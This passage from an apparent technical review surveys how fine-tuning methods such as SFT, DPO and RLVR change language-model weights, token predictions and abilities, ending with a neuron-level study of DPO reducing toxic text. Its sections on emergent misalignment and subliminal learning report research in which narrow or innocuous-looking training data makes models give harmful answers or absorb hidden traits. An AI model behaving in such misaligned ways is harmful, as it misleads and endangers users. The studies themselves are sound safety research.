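The assumptions are demanding: linearised training, pairs that a single delta can order correctly, and sparse gradients, which the theory takes as given. Combining many sparse vectors can also fill in the gaps. For GPT-2 Small, the authors bound the number of support pairs at 14 out of 100, and about 9% of the entries in a typical $\Phi_i$ were not near zero. Multiplying the two gives more than 100%, so the theorem allows a completely dense delta. For GPT-2 Medium, the same calculation allows up to 57%. (The two ingredients come from different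 datasets, so this is only a rough check.)

The theorem also concerns plain gradient descent. Adam rescales gradients, so an entry that is always tiny but never zero can produce a step of ordinary size. This fits Altaf's fp32 runs, in which DPO changed almost every weight. Cancellation might still affect which changes are largest, but it can't explain on its own why some weights don't change at all.

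### Rank needs a noise baseline

The number of changed weights doesn't show how many independent directions the changes span. The usual measure of that is rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found deltas with 99.8% of the maximum possible rank for DPO on Tülu 3 8B and more than 99% for KTO, PRIME and GRPO models. Even a sparse delta like these can have full rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, though only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero. Random rounding errors tend to give full rank too.

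Altaf shows how the choice of measure affects the conclusion. Suppose a delta has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. Its rank is 1,000. Its stable rank, the measure used earlier for activations, is $(10^2 + 999\times 1^2)/10^2$, or about 11. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because the matrix has one strong direction and 999 weak ones.

To tell which deltas are unusual, Altaf compared them with random matrices of the same shape. The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over matrices. The first two columns are percentages of the highest possible rank.

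| Matrix | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Stable rank | Squared length in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta from SFT | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Delta from training on Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Delta from DPO | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Delta from DPO, half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Delta from training on shuffled words | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
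| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The SFT delta looks almost like noise by the simple count, but it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text gives almost the same figures as training on instruction data, and training on text with its words in random order gives the most concentrated delta, so concentration isn't specific to alignment training.

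The swapped-label run is the most useful control for preference tuning. Altaf took the DPO pairs and reversed the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the ordinary DPO model ranked the preferred response higher 65% of the time and the control 51%, about chance. Yet the two models' deltas had the same size and nearly the same shape. The experiment used one small model with modest preference learning, but it shows that a concentrated DPO delta needn't reflect any learned preference.

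The directions of the deltas did carry some information about the labels. The cosine similarity was 0.084 between two ordinary DPO runs with different seeds and mostly different pairs, and 0.040 between an ordinary run and the control that used the same pairs. Both are small, but two random vectors with this many entries would have a cosine below 0.0001. Still, a cosine of 0.084 is an angle of 85°, so two runs of the same method on the same kind of data can produce deltas that are almost at right angles.

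Altaf also uses noise to test a claim about the superficial alignment hypothesis. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices, a measure based on how evenly the singular values are spread. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%. When Altaf instead added a random delta of the same size to the base model's matrices, the effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to about 4%. A nearly constant effective rank therefore doesn't show whether a change to the weights improved the model, barely affected it or ruined it.

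In OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, the SFT delta was 9.8% as long as the weights, while the DPO and reinforcement-learning deltas were each under 0.5%. Rounding matters much more for such small deltas. In the stored checkpoints, 39% of the DPO delta's entries and 52% of the reinforcement-learning delta's were exactly zero. Only 13% of the DPO delta's singular values and 3% of the reinforcement-learning delta's were larger than the largest that rounding error alone produced in Altaf's simulation.

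The same study shows that a plausible-looking spectrum does not prove that the right checkpoint was subtracted. The released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of the base model, so the two sets of weights are unrelated. Its cosine with a separately published mid-training checkpoint was 0.995, so that checkpoint was probably the starting point. But the difference between the unrelated models had almost the same stable rank as the real SFT delta.

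### Spectra after SFT and RLVR

A delta can also change the spectrum of the weights it is added to. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left the singular values of the full weight matrices almost unchanged and turned their strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. In one comparison, the SFT and RLVR models both started from Qwen3 14B and reached similar math scores. They also found the RLVR pattern in one DPO model and one SimPO model, both trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

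It is tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning protects the spectrum. A follow-up with the same first author, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, corrects this reading by asking what a delta with no preferred direction would do. To first order, singular value $i$ changes by

$$\Delta\sigma_i \approx u_i^\top\,\Delta W\,v_i.$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values but about 16.8 million independent directions in which it can change. If a delta points in a random direction, the part that changes the singular values has only about 1/4,096 of the delta's squared length, or about 1.6% of its length. The rest of the delta turns the singular directions.

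Zhu, Cong and colleagues compared real deltas with this reference. For an RLVR run on a 1.5-billion-weight model, the squared change in the spectrum was 1.02 to 1.35 times what a directionless delta would give, depending on the type of matrix. For the SFT stage before it, the ratio was 89 to 1,364. RLVR therefore does not specially preserve the spectrum. SFT is the unusual case, because its delta was strongly aligned with the existing singular directions. The SFT and DPO deltas in Altaf's experiments were highly concentrated, but a delta with a few strong directions of its own does not necessarily change the spectrum of the weights much.

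The remaining spectral changes contributed little to what the model learned from RLVR. Restoring the base model's singular values while keeping the new directions preserved most of the gains. Combining the new singular values with the base model's directions did not produce comparable gains. These tests cover only RLVR. The stable spectrum in two preference-tuned models doesn't show that the same holds for DPO, because a small delta without special structure would also leave the spectrum nearly unchanged.

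### How much rank training needs

The rank of a finished delta can differ from the rank that training needed. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab tested how much rank training needs in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) by training LoRA adapters of different ranks. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 could match full fine-tuning. In SFT, the rank needed depended on how much there was to learn. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

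Rank 1 here means one direction per adapted matrix, so the whole model still changes in many directions. Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which has no rank limit, produces deltas with more than 99% of full rank. Much of that rank must be unnecessary for the task, at least in the settings where rank 1 was enough.

Zhu and colleagues think this supports their theory, since a small adapter could approximate the modest changes that RLVR makes outside the strongest directions. They also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its two thin matrices from the strongest components of the pretrained weights. In RLVR on mathematics, PiSSA did not clearly outperform ordinary LoRA, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. These results fit their account, but none of the runs used preference data, so they don't settle how much rank preference tuning needs.

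### The angle between SFT and DPO

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of methods in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several losses on answers to mathematics problems. A larger model wrote the answers, except in online GRPO, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on its own answers. All runs used the same random seed and rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices only. The angles below come from the cosine similarity between each method's delta and the SFT delta.

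| Method | What it trains on | Cosine with SFT | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Correct answers only | 0.977 | 12° |
| RIFT | All answers, weighted by correctness | 0.967 | 15° |
| Offline GRPO | All answers, scored relative to others for the same problem | 0.74 | 42° |
| DFT | All answers, with less weight on tokens the model finds unlikely | 0.572 | 55° |
| DPO | Pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer | 0.06 | 87° |
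| Online GRPO | The model's own answers | 0.025 | 89° |

Nikolich and colleagues summarise the separation between DPO and the other methods as 74° to 89°, but the deltas are still somewhat related. They compared the ten strongest output directions of the SFT and DPO deltas in each matrix. In the median matrix, the closest match was 54.6° apart, compared with around 80° for random directions in spaces of this size.

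Differences in learning rate and dataset size seriously confound the comparison. DPO ran at a learning rate of 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate for SFT, because it diverged at higher rates. It also had only about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods that used the fixed answers had about 75,000 examples. By the checkpoint used in the comparison, DPO had gone through its data many times, while SFT had seen less than half of its own.

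SFT runs whose learning rates differed tenfold gave deltas with a cosine of about 0.55, or an angle of 57°. So the learning rate alone can turn a delta a long way, but not by the 87° between SFT at the high rate and DPO. By the triangle inequality, that 87° can't exceed the 57° between the two SFT deltas plus the angle between SFT at the low rate and DPO. At matched learning rates, SFT and DPO would therefore still be at least 30° apart. The true angle could be much larger, and it would include the effect of the different data as well as the loss.

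The overall angle between two deltas also depends on the random seed. At the lowest learning rate, two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07, about the same as SFT and DPO with a shared seed. This is because LoRA represents the delta as a product $BA$, in which $A$ starts with random values. At a low learning rate $A$ hardly moves, so the delta acts mostly on the input directions $A$ started with. The strongest output directions of the two SFT runs still had a cosine of 0.99, while those of SFT and DPO averaged 0.11. This is better evidence than the overall angle that the two methods change the model differently, although the difference in learning rate also affects it.

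The starting model scored 94.0% on GSM8K in the main comparison. SFT on the larger model's answers lowered this to 87% to 88%, as did the methods in the table from RFT to DFT. DPO left accuracy almost unchanged at 93.5%, with a delta one-thirteenth as long as SFT's. Online GRPO also stayed close to the starting accuracy, with a delta about a tenth as long as SFT's.

Finally, Nikolich and colleagues tested whether the tuned models lie in the same low-loss region. They measured the loss along a straight line from one delta to another, looking for a loss barrier, which is a stretch where the loss is higher than at both ends. They found no barrier between the two SFT runs with different seeds, even though the deltas of those runs were almost at right angles. They also found none between SFT and offline GRPO.

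Along the second half of the path from RIFT to DPO, the loss rises from 3.82 to 7.06 and then to 8.64, which is the loss of the DPO model itself. The paper reports a sharp barrier on this path, but these values have no peak between the two models. The loss measured how likely each model was to give the final answer immediately after the question. The DPO model writes much longer solutions before it answers, so it scores badly on this measure even though it solves more problems than RIFT. Measuring the accuracy of complete solutions along the path would be a fairer test of whether a barrier separates the models.

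## Measuring the outputs: which predictions change

As the DPO model's poor score in the last comparison illustrates, every measurement of outputs depends on the text it uses.

The usual procedure steps through a response to a prompt one token at a time. At each position, the base and fine-tuned models receive the same preceding text, and each returns a distribution over the next token. A simple way to compare them is the base rank, which is where the response's actual next token falls when the base model's predictions are sorted from most to least likely. The other usual measures are the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token and the KL divergence between their distributions.

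These measures can give conflicting results. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the tuned model swaps them, the top token changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If tuning raises the probability of the base model's top token from 0.40 to 0.99, the token's rank is still 1, although its log-ratio is 0.91.

The choice of text on which to compare the models matters even more. Suppose a base model tends to follow a question with more questions, while the tuned model begins "Thank you for asking!" and answers. On the tuned model's text, the base model's context already includes that opening, and its predictions may match the tuned model's from there on. On the base model's text, the tuned model has to continue a list of questions, and the predictions may differ in many places or few. The tuned model's text also leaves out whatever that model no longer writes.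 If DPO makes the preferred responses in its training data less likely, as it often does, a comparison on the tuned model's text may not show it.

### Style words and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared models in this way to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. They had aligned models answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, and looked up each token's rank in the base model's predictions. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. They called tokens outside the top three "shifted" and reported that these made up 5% to 7% of tokens across three pairs of 7B models, although the 92.2% figure implies 7.8% for Llama 2.

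The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's top choices already included "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without further training by giving base models a fixed prompt with a system message and as few as three example answers in an assistant's style. On the researchers' own evaluation, the prompted models matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama 2 70B Chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF.

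This is good evidence that base models already hold much of what an assistant needs. It provides little evidence about preference tuning in particular, because only one of the three pairs had any, and that pair compares the base model with the model after both SFT and RLHF. Changing a style word can also affect more than style, since starting an answer with "I cannot" instead of "Here" turns help into a refusal.

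The hypothesis itself was vague about what counts as knowledge and what counts as format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T, \text{ given } \theta.$$

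A prompt, a small training set and adapter weights all count as parts of such programs. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper bound on its length. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following with Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, programs as small as 151 kilobytes reached strong performance on some tasks.

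Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that scores on many tasks keep rising through a great deal of post-training. The new definition is compatible with this. With only the pretrained weights, Vergara-Browne and colleagues typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before scores levelled off. Much shorter programs reached the same scores when they used the post-trained weights. On this account, post-training makes good performance much easier to reach, which is a large practical change even if pretraining supplied most of the information.

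### How the change is spread over a response

Lin and colleagues found that the base and aligned models' predictions differed most near the start of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's chosen token had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions, ordered from most to least likely. By the end of long answers, the base model gave the chosen token a probability close to 1.

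Preference tuning produces this pattern on its own. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 8B model trained with iterative DPO against the SFT checkpoint it started from, so the comparison excludes the effect of SFT. Across 1,000 instructions, the KL divergence between the two models was high for the first tokens and then fell sharply.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on truncated responses. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with a correction for response length.

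| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.5% |
| Full responses | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |

The first half of each response was enough to produce the full gain, but the first quarter produced none, so the useful signal wasn't confined to the opening words. The full gain is only 3.4 points, so small differences between the rows are hard to interpret. Reward models trained on human-written responses also did about as well with the first half as with the whole, so the pattern doesn't arise only because language models wrote the data.

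*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a response has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts how refusals continue, so the error signal at the later positions is close to zero. Under an assumption about this consistency, the paper proves that the first gradient steps of SFT or DPO mainly change the early tokens. The proof covers only gradients at the base weights, not the whole training run.

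Alignment tuning also narrows the range of likely continuations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures this with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing between. Alignment tuning typically cut it by a factor of two to five, and by as much as ten at the first positions, from 12 to 1.2. A base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when it was given a short opening in the style of an aligned model, as expected if the base model could already produce the narrower continuations.

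RLVR changes even fewer positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The test text was the trained models' own solutions to problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from their midpoint:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}+\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}).$$

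The divergence between the base and trained models' predictions was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, which used GRPO with fairly strict limits on each update, and at more than 83% for DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser limits and no KL penalty. The average divergence was highest at the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops, though individual solutions varied widely. Even at the positions that changed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL.

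SFT on the same base model changed many more positions and raised the divergence along the whole response. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast in Qwen3 14B. They trained it on the same mathematics questions either with GRPO or with SFT on solutions from Qwen3 32B.

| | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| KL from base, mathematics questions | 0.084 | 0.372 |
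| KL from base, general instructions | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average shift in token rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |

These SFT figures are for solutions without long reasoning. A second SFT model was trained on solutions with long reasoning. When asked for a resignation email, it produced 158 tokens whose rank had shifted, including many instances of "Wait", compared with 14 for the GRPO model. The two models differ in both training method and data source, because GRPO trains on the model's own answers, while this SFT data came from another model. The data source may explain much of the difference, since SFT on a model's own correct answers also left most of its stored weights unchanged, as noted earlier.

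The disagreement also looks concentrated when the base model writes the text. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, had Qwen3-0.6B-Base solve mathematics problems and scored each position by how little probability Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, assigned to the base model's likely next tokens. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the notable disagreement. The largest disagreements clustered about 5% of the way into a response and often fell on words that set out a plan.

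They also fell where the base model was uncertain, but this partly follows from how the score is defined. The score is the cross-entropy, which equals the base model's entropy plus a KL divergence, so uncertain positions score higher even if the two models agree perfectly. The models also differ in size by more than a factor of ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate fine-tuning. *Nudging* (2024) avoids both problems by comparing base models with their own aligned versions and measuring whether their top choices agree, and it found the same link to uncertainty.

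### How a few tokens redirect an answer

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers a lot even if it changes only a few token predictions. Each token becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early difference can change the rest of the answer.

*Sparse but Critical* tested this by letting one model write a solution and swapping in a single token from the other model wherever the two models' distributions differed strongly. The first model then continued from that token. The results below are for AIME 2024, and the counts exclude swaps where both models chose the same token.

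| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per solution | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens accounts for nearly all the benefit of RLVR on this test. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, which suggests that the benefit is spread over many token choices. The swapped tokens usually looked reasonable to a human reader, and some were near-synonyms of the originals. The base model's improvement still depended on the trained model, which supplied the tokens and whose predictions helped determine where to put them.

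Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains 20 decisions, and a single bad one ruins it. The base model gets each decision right 80% of the time, and the tuned model 95% of the time. Their predictions are identical at the other 98% of positions, so the average KL divergence is only about 0.002 per token. Yet the chance of getting all 20 decisions right rises from $0.80^{20}$, or 1.2%, to $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the exponential decay in the chance of success as a reasoning chain gets longer the "multiplicative barrier", and argues that RLVR overcomes it by improving the steps a model can already do.

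### New abilities or likelier ones

The same arithmetic bears on a long dispute about whether post-training gives a model new abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates two cases. Elicitation makes behaviour that the model could already reach more reliable, and creation extends what it can reach. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

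$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Some argue that if the base model solves as many problems as the tuned model when both have hundreds of attempts, training has only made existing solutions more likely. The table applies this test to the imaginary models above, with 20 decisions and with 60.

| Decisions | Base, 1 attempt | Tuned, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Tuned, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
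| 20 | 1.2% | 36% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 0.00015% | 4.6% | 0.04% | over 99.9% |

Fine-tuning changed each decision by the same amount in both rows. But if we judge by 256 attempts, it seems to elicit an existing ability in the first row and create a new one in the second.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, central to the dispute. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, where the starting models were base models, and on code and visual reasoning. The RLVR models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models solved more with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR version at $k=128$. They concluded that RLVR makes correct solutions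 easier to sample but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could extend that range.

A model with many attempts can reach the right number by luck, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a version of pass@k that also requires correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already checked some reasoning by hand. On the hardest school mathematics problems that each model could solve, the base model had a valid solution for 24 of 25 and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. Luck doesn't explain the base model's success on those problems, but the samples for the harder AIME problems were too small to conclude much from.

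Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asks whether the curves cross. The estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars can't establish a crossing. Yang used a method that handles the whole curve at once to test nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues used. At the usual limits on response length, only one model showed a crossing, narrowly, and none did after correction for multiple tests.

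The length limit mattered a great deal. One base model reached an 8,000-token limit before finishing in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its RLVR version, and every unfinished attempt counted as wrong. On the same problems, the crossing became statistically clear only when the limit was 32,000 tokens. On 1,060 new competition problems with that higher limit, two 1.5B models fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while the results did not support a loss for two 7B models.

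Where the loss was real, it came from a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Hard problems became easier on average, but for 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the tuned model kept giving one wrong answer, often the one the base model already gave most. It still failed on most of these problems when started with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning. Yang also trained models from one small base model and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while an SFT version stayed ahead throughout.

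Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during RLVR and found that some problems the base model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable. A larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, so pass@256 fell.

Other experiments show gains that are hard to describe as mere reweighting. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4B model solved none of the tasks in one puzzle family in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after staged reinforcement learning. Zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't mean zero probability, however, as the row with 60 decisions shows. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When SFT came first, reinforcement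 learning only sharpened the distribution.

The results on combining skills conflict more directly. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a model that had learned two functions separately could learn through reinforcement learning alone to apply one after the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such gain. Its models learned to chain three to five sub-problems only if SFT had included chains of two.

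Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that both can be right, because the outcome depends on the starting model. If complete solutions already appear in the model's samples, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If the model has the separate skills but never combines them, no attempt earns a reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some checkpoints that performed every step reliably didn't improve at all with reinforcement learning, but a little supervised practice at combining steps allowed large gains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) fits this account. In a controlled setting, pass@128 rose only when the training problems were hard but still within the model's reach.

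Qu's account explains the evidence best. On this account, whether RLVR extends what a model can do depends on the model, the task and the number of attempts allowed. All of these studies use tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show whether RLHF or DPO extends what a model can do.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning also changes answers to prompts unlike any in its training data. One common effect is forgetting, where the model loses skill on earlier tasks. When Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on mathematics alone, its score on following general instructions fell from 69.2% to about 42% with SFT but rose slightly to 70.0% with GRPO. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports average losses of 4 to 8 points on general benchmarks after SFT and almost none after reinforcement learning.

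*RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld and colleagues, argues that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on prompts from the *new* task, predicts how much it forgets, and that the training algorithm isn't the real cause. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own samples, which favours solutions close to the starting model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the fit between KL divergence and forgetting had an $R^2$ of 0.96 across several kinds of SFT and reinforcement learning. A fit that close would let researchers estimate forgetting without test data for the old tasks.

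A second study, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), found a much weaker link between the KL divergence and the loss on other tasks. The correlation was 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. GRPO again had less drift and less forgetting than SFT, but a larger divergence didn't always go with more forgetting. The KL estimates used only 100 examples, and noise in them would have weakened the correlation somewhat.

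The first-order formulas suggest an imperfect link between KL divergence on the new task and forgetting. A training step's effect on an old task depends on the size of the push and on the kernel $K(x',x)$ that couples the two texts, but the KL divergence reflects only the push. Similar tasks may have similar couplings, in which case the push alone would predict forgetting well. This is only a plausible reading, and *RL's Razor* leaves open both the mechanism and whether the link holds for the largest models. Neither study settles the matter for DPO, which, like SFT, often trains on fixed responses from other models.

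### Narrow data with broad effects

On prompts unlike the fine-tuning data, a model sometimes gains a new behaviour rather than losing a skill. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty benchmark fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the model's activations before fine-tuning raised the honesty score above its original level and roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. So the fine-tuned model still responded to that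 earlier direction.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that after narrow training, the model answered some questions much worse than others. Its activations on a question before the training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The activation shifts that training caused on the training prompts also overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the test questions.

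The update rule would produce such an overlap, because a gradient step on one text also changes the model's predictions on other texts with similar activations. If a model processes financial advice in much the same way as advice in general, training it to give reckless financial advice should make its other advice more reckless too. But the overlap is a correlation, and doesn't show that the shared part of the shifts causes the misaligned answers.

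### Traits in unrelated data

The training data in emergent misalignment are visibly bad, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a teacher model is given a prompt saying that it is obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes favours cats too, even in the style of its replies ("Purrfect!").

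Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. It applies if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, and it follows from the first-order expansion. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small delta $\Delta\theta_T$. On any text $x$, its logits then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\,\Delta\theta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its own delta is

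$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\,J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta\theta_T, \qquad \Delta\theta_S\cdot\Delta\theta_T = \eta\,\|J(x)\,\Delta\theta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's delta, whatever the text is about. If the teacher's delta came from a small gradient step that made it more likely to express a liking for cats, then to first order the student's step on number sequences can't make the student less likely to do so, and will usually make it slightly more likely. If the two models start from different weights, their Jacobians differ, and the dot product of the student's step with the teacher's delta can be negative.

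The theorem gives only the direction of the effect. The gain could be far too small to notice, and nothing guarantees it over a long training run. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the cat experiment, because the teacher there got its trait from a prompt and so has no weight delta.

The effect has appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to the low-rank form of the update, at least in the open-weight models it studies. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether this explanation holds for the GPT models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

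## A case studied inside the model: how DPO reduces toxic text

Preference tuning with DPO on suitable pairs makes a language model much less likely to continue a text with insults and swear words. Measuring outputs shows which predictions fine-tuning changed, but not which parts of the network changed them. Several teams have traced this effect down to individual neurons.

### The pairs, the probe and the prompts

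In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) started from GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 355 million weights and 24 layers. They generated their own preference pairs, using Wikipedia sentences as prompts. They produced the preferred continuation by taking the model's most likely token at each step. For the rejected continuation they used PPLM, a technique that shifts a model's activations during generation towards whatever a classifier detects, in this case toxic text. This produced 24,576 pairs, and DPO stopped improving after about 6,000 of them. Because the model already produced the preferred continuations by default, it mainly had to learn to avoid the toxic ones.

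The classifier was a linear probe. Lee and colleagues averaged the last layer's residual stream over all positions in a text and trained a single vector $w_{\mathrm{tox}}$ whose dot product with this average separates toxic from harmless comments. They trained the probe on a public set of 561,808 labelled comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They used the same probe to guide PPLM and later to find toxic neurons. The rejected texts for GPT-2 Medium therefore came from pushing activations along $w_{\mathrm{tox}}$, and we should expect DPO to push those activations in the opposite direction.

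The test used 1,199 prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, chosen because they elicit extremely toxic continuations. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1, and DPO lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better) rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with a swear word, and the tuned model with "work" and a compliment.

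### Toxic neurons that fire less

To find the source of the toxic text, Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose output directions $v_i$ had the highest cosine similarity with $w_{\mathrm{tox}}$. The top tokens of one such neuron, in layer 19, were "garbage", "trash" and several swear words. Subtracting a multiple of its output direction from the last layer's residual stream lowered the toxicity score to 0.305 without any training, so the direction affects what the model writes.

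DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every weight vector compared, including these neurons' input and output directions, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. But the neurons' average activations fell. Since a neuron's activation is $\varphi(k_i\cdot h)$ and its input direction $k_i$ had hardly moved, the cause had to be a change in $h$, the residual stream that reaches the neuron. At layer 19, $h$ had shifted in a consistent direction across prompts, out of the region where the toxic neuron fires.

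Lee and colleagues traced this shift to small changes in the output directions of many neurons in earlier layers. They were surprised to find that most of those directions had moved against the shift. These changes still add to the shift when a neuron's activation is negative, because multiplying a change by a negative number reverses its direction. GPT-2's activation function gives small negative values for negative inputs, and most neurons have slightly negative activations most of the time.

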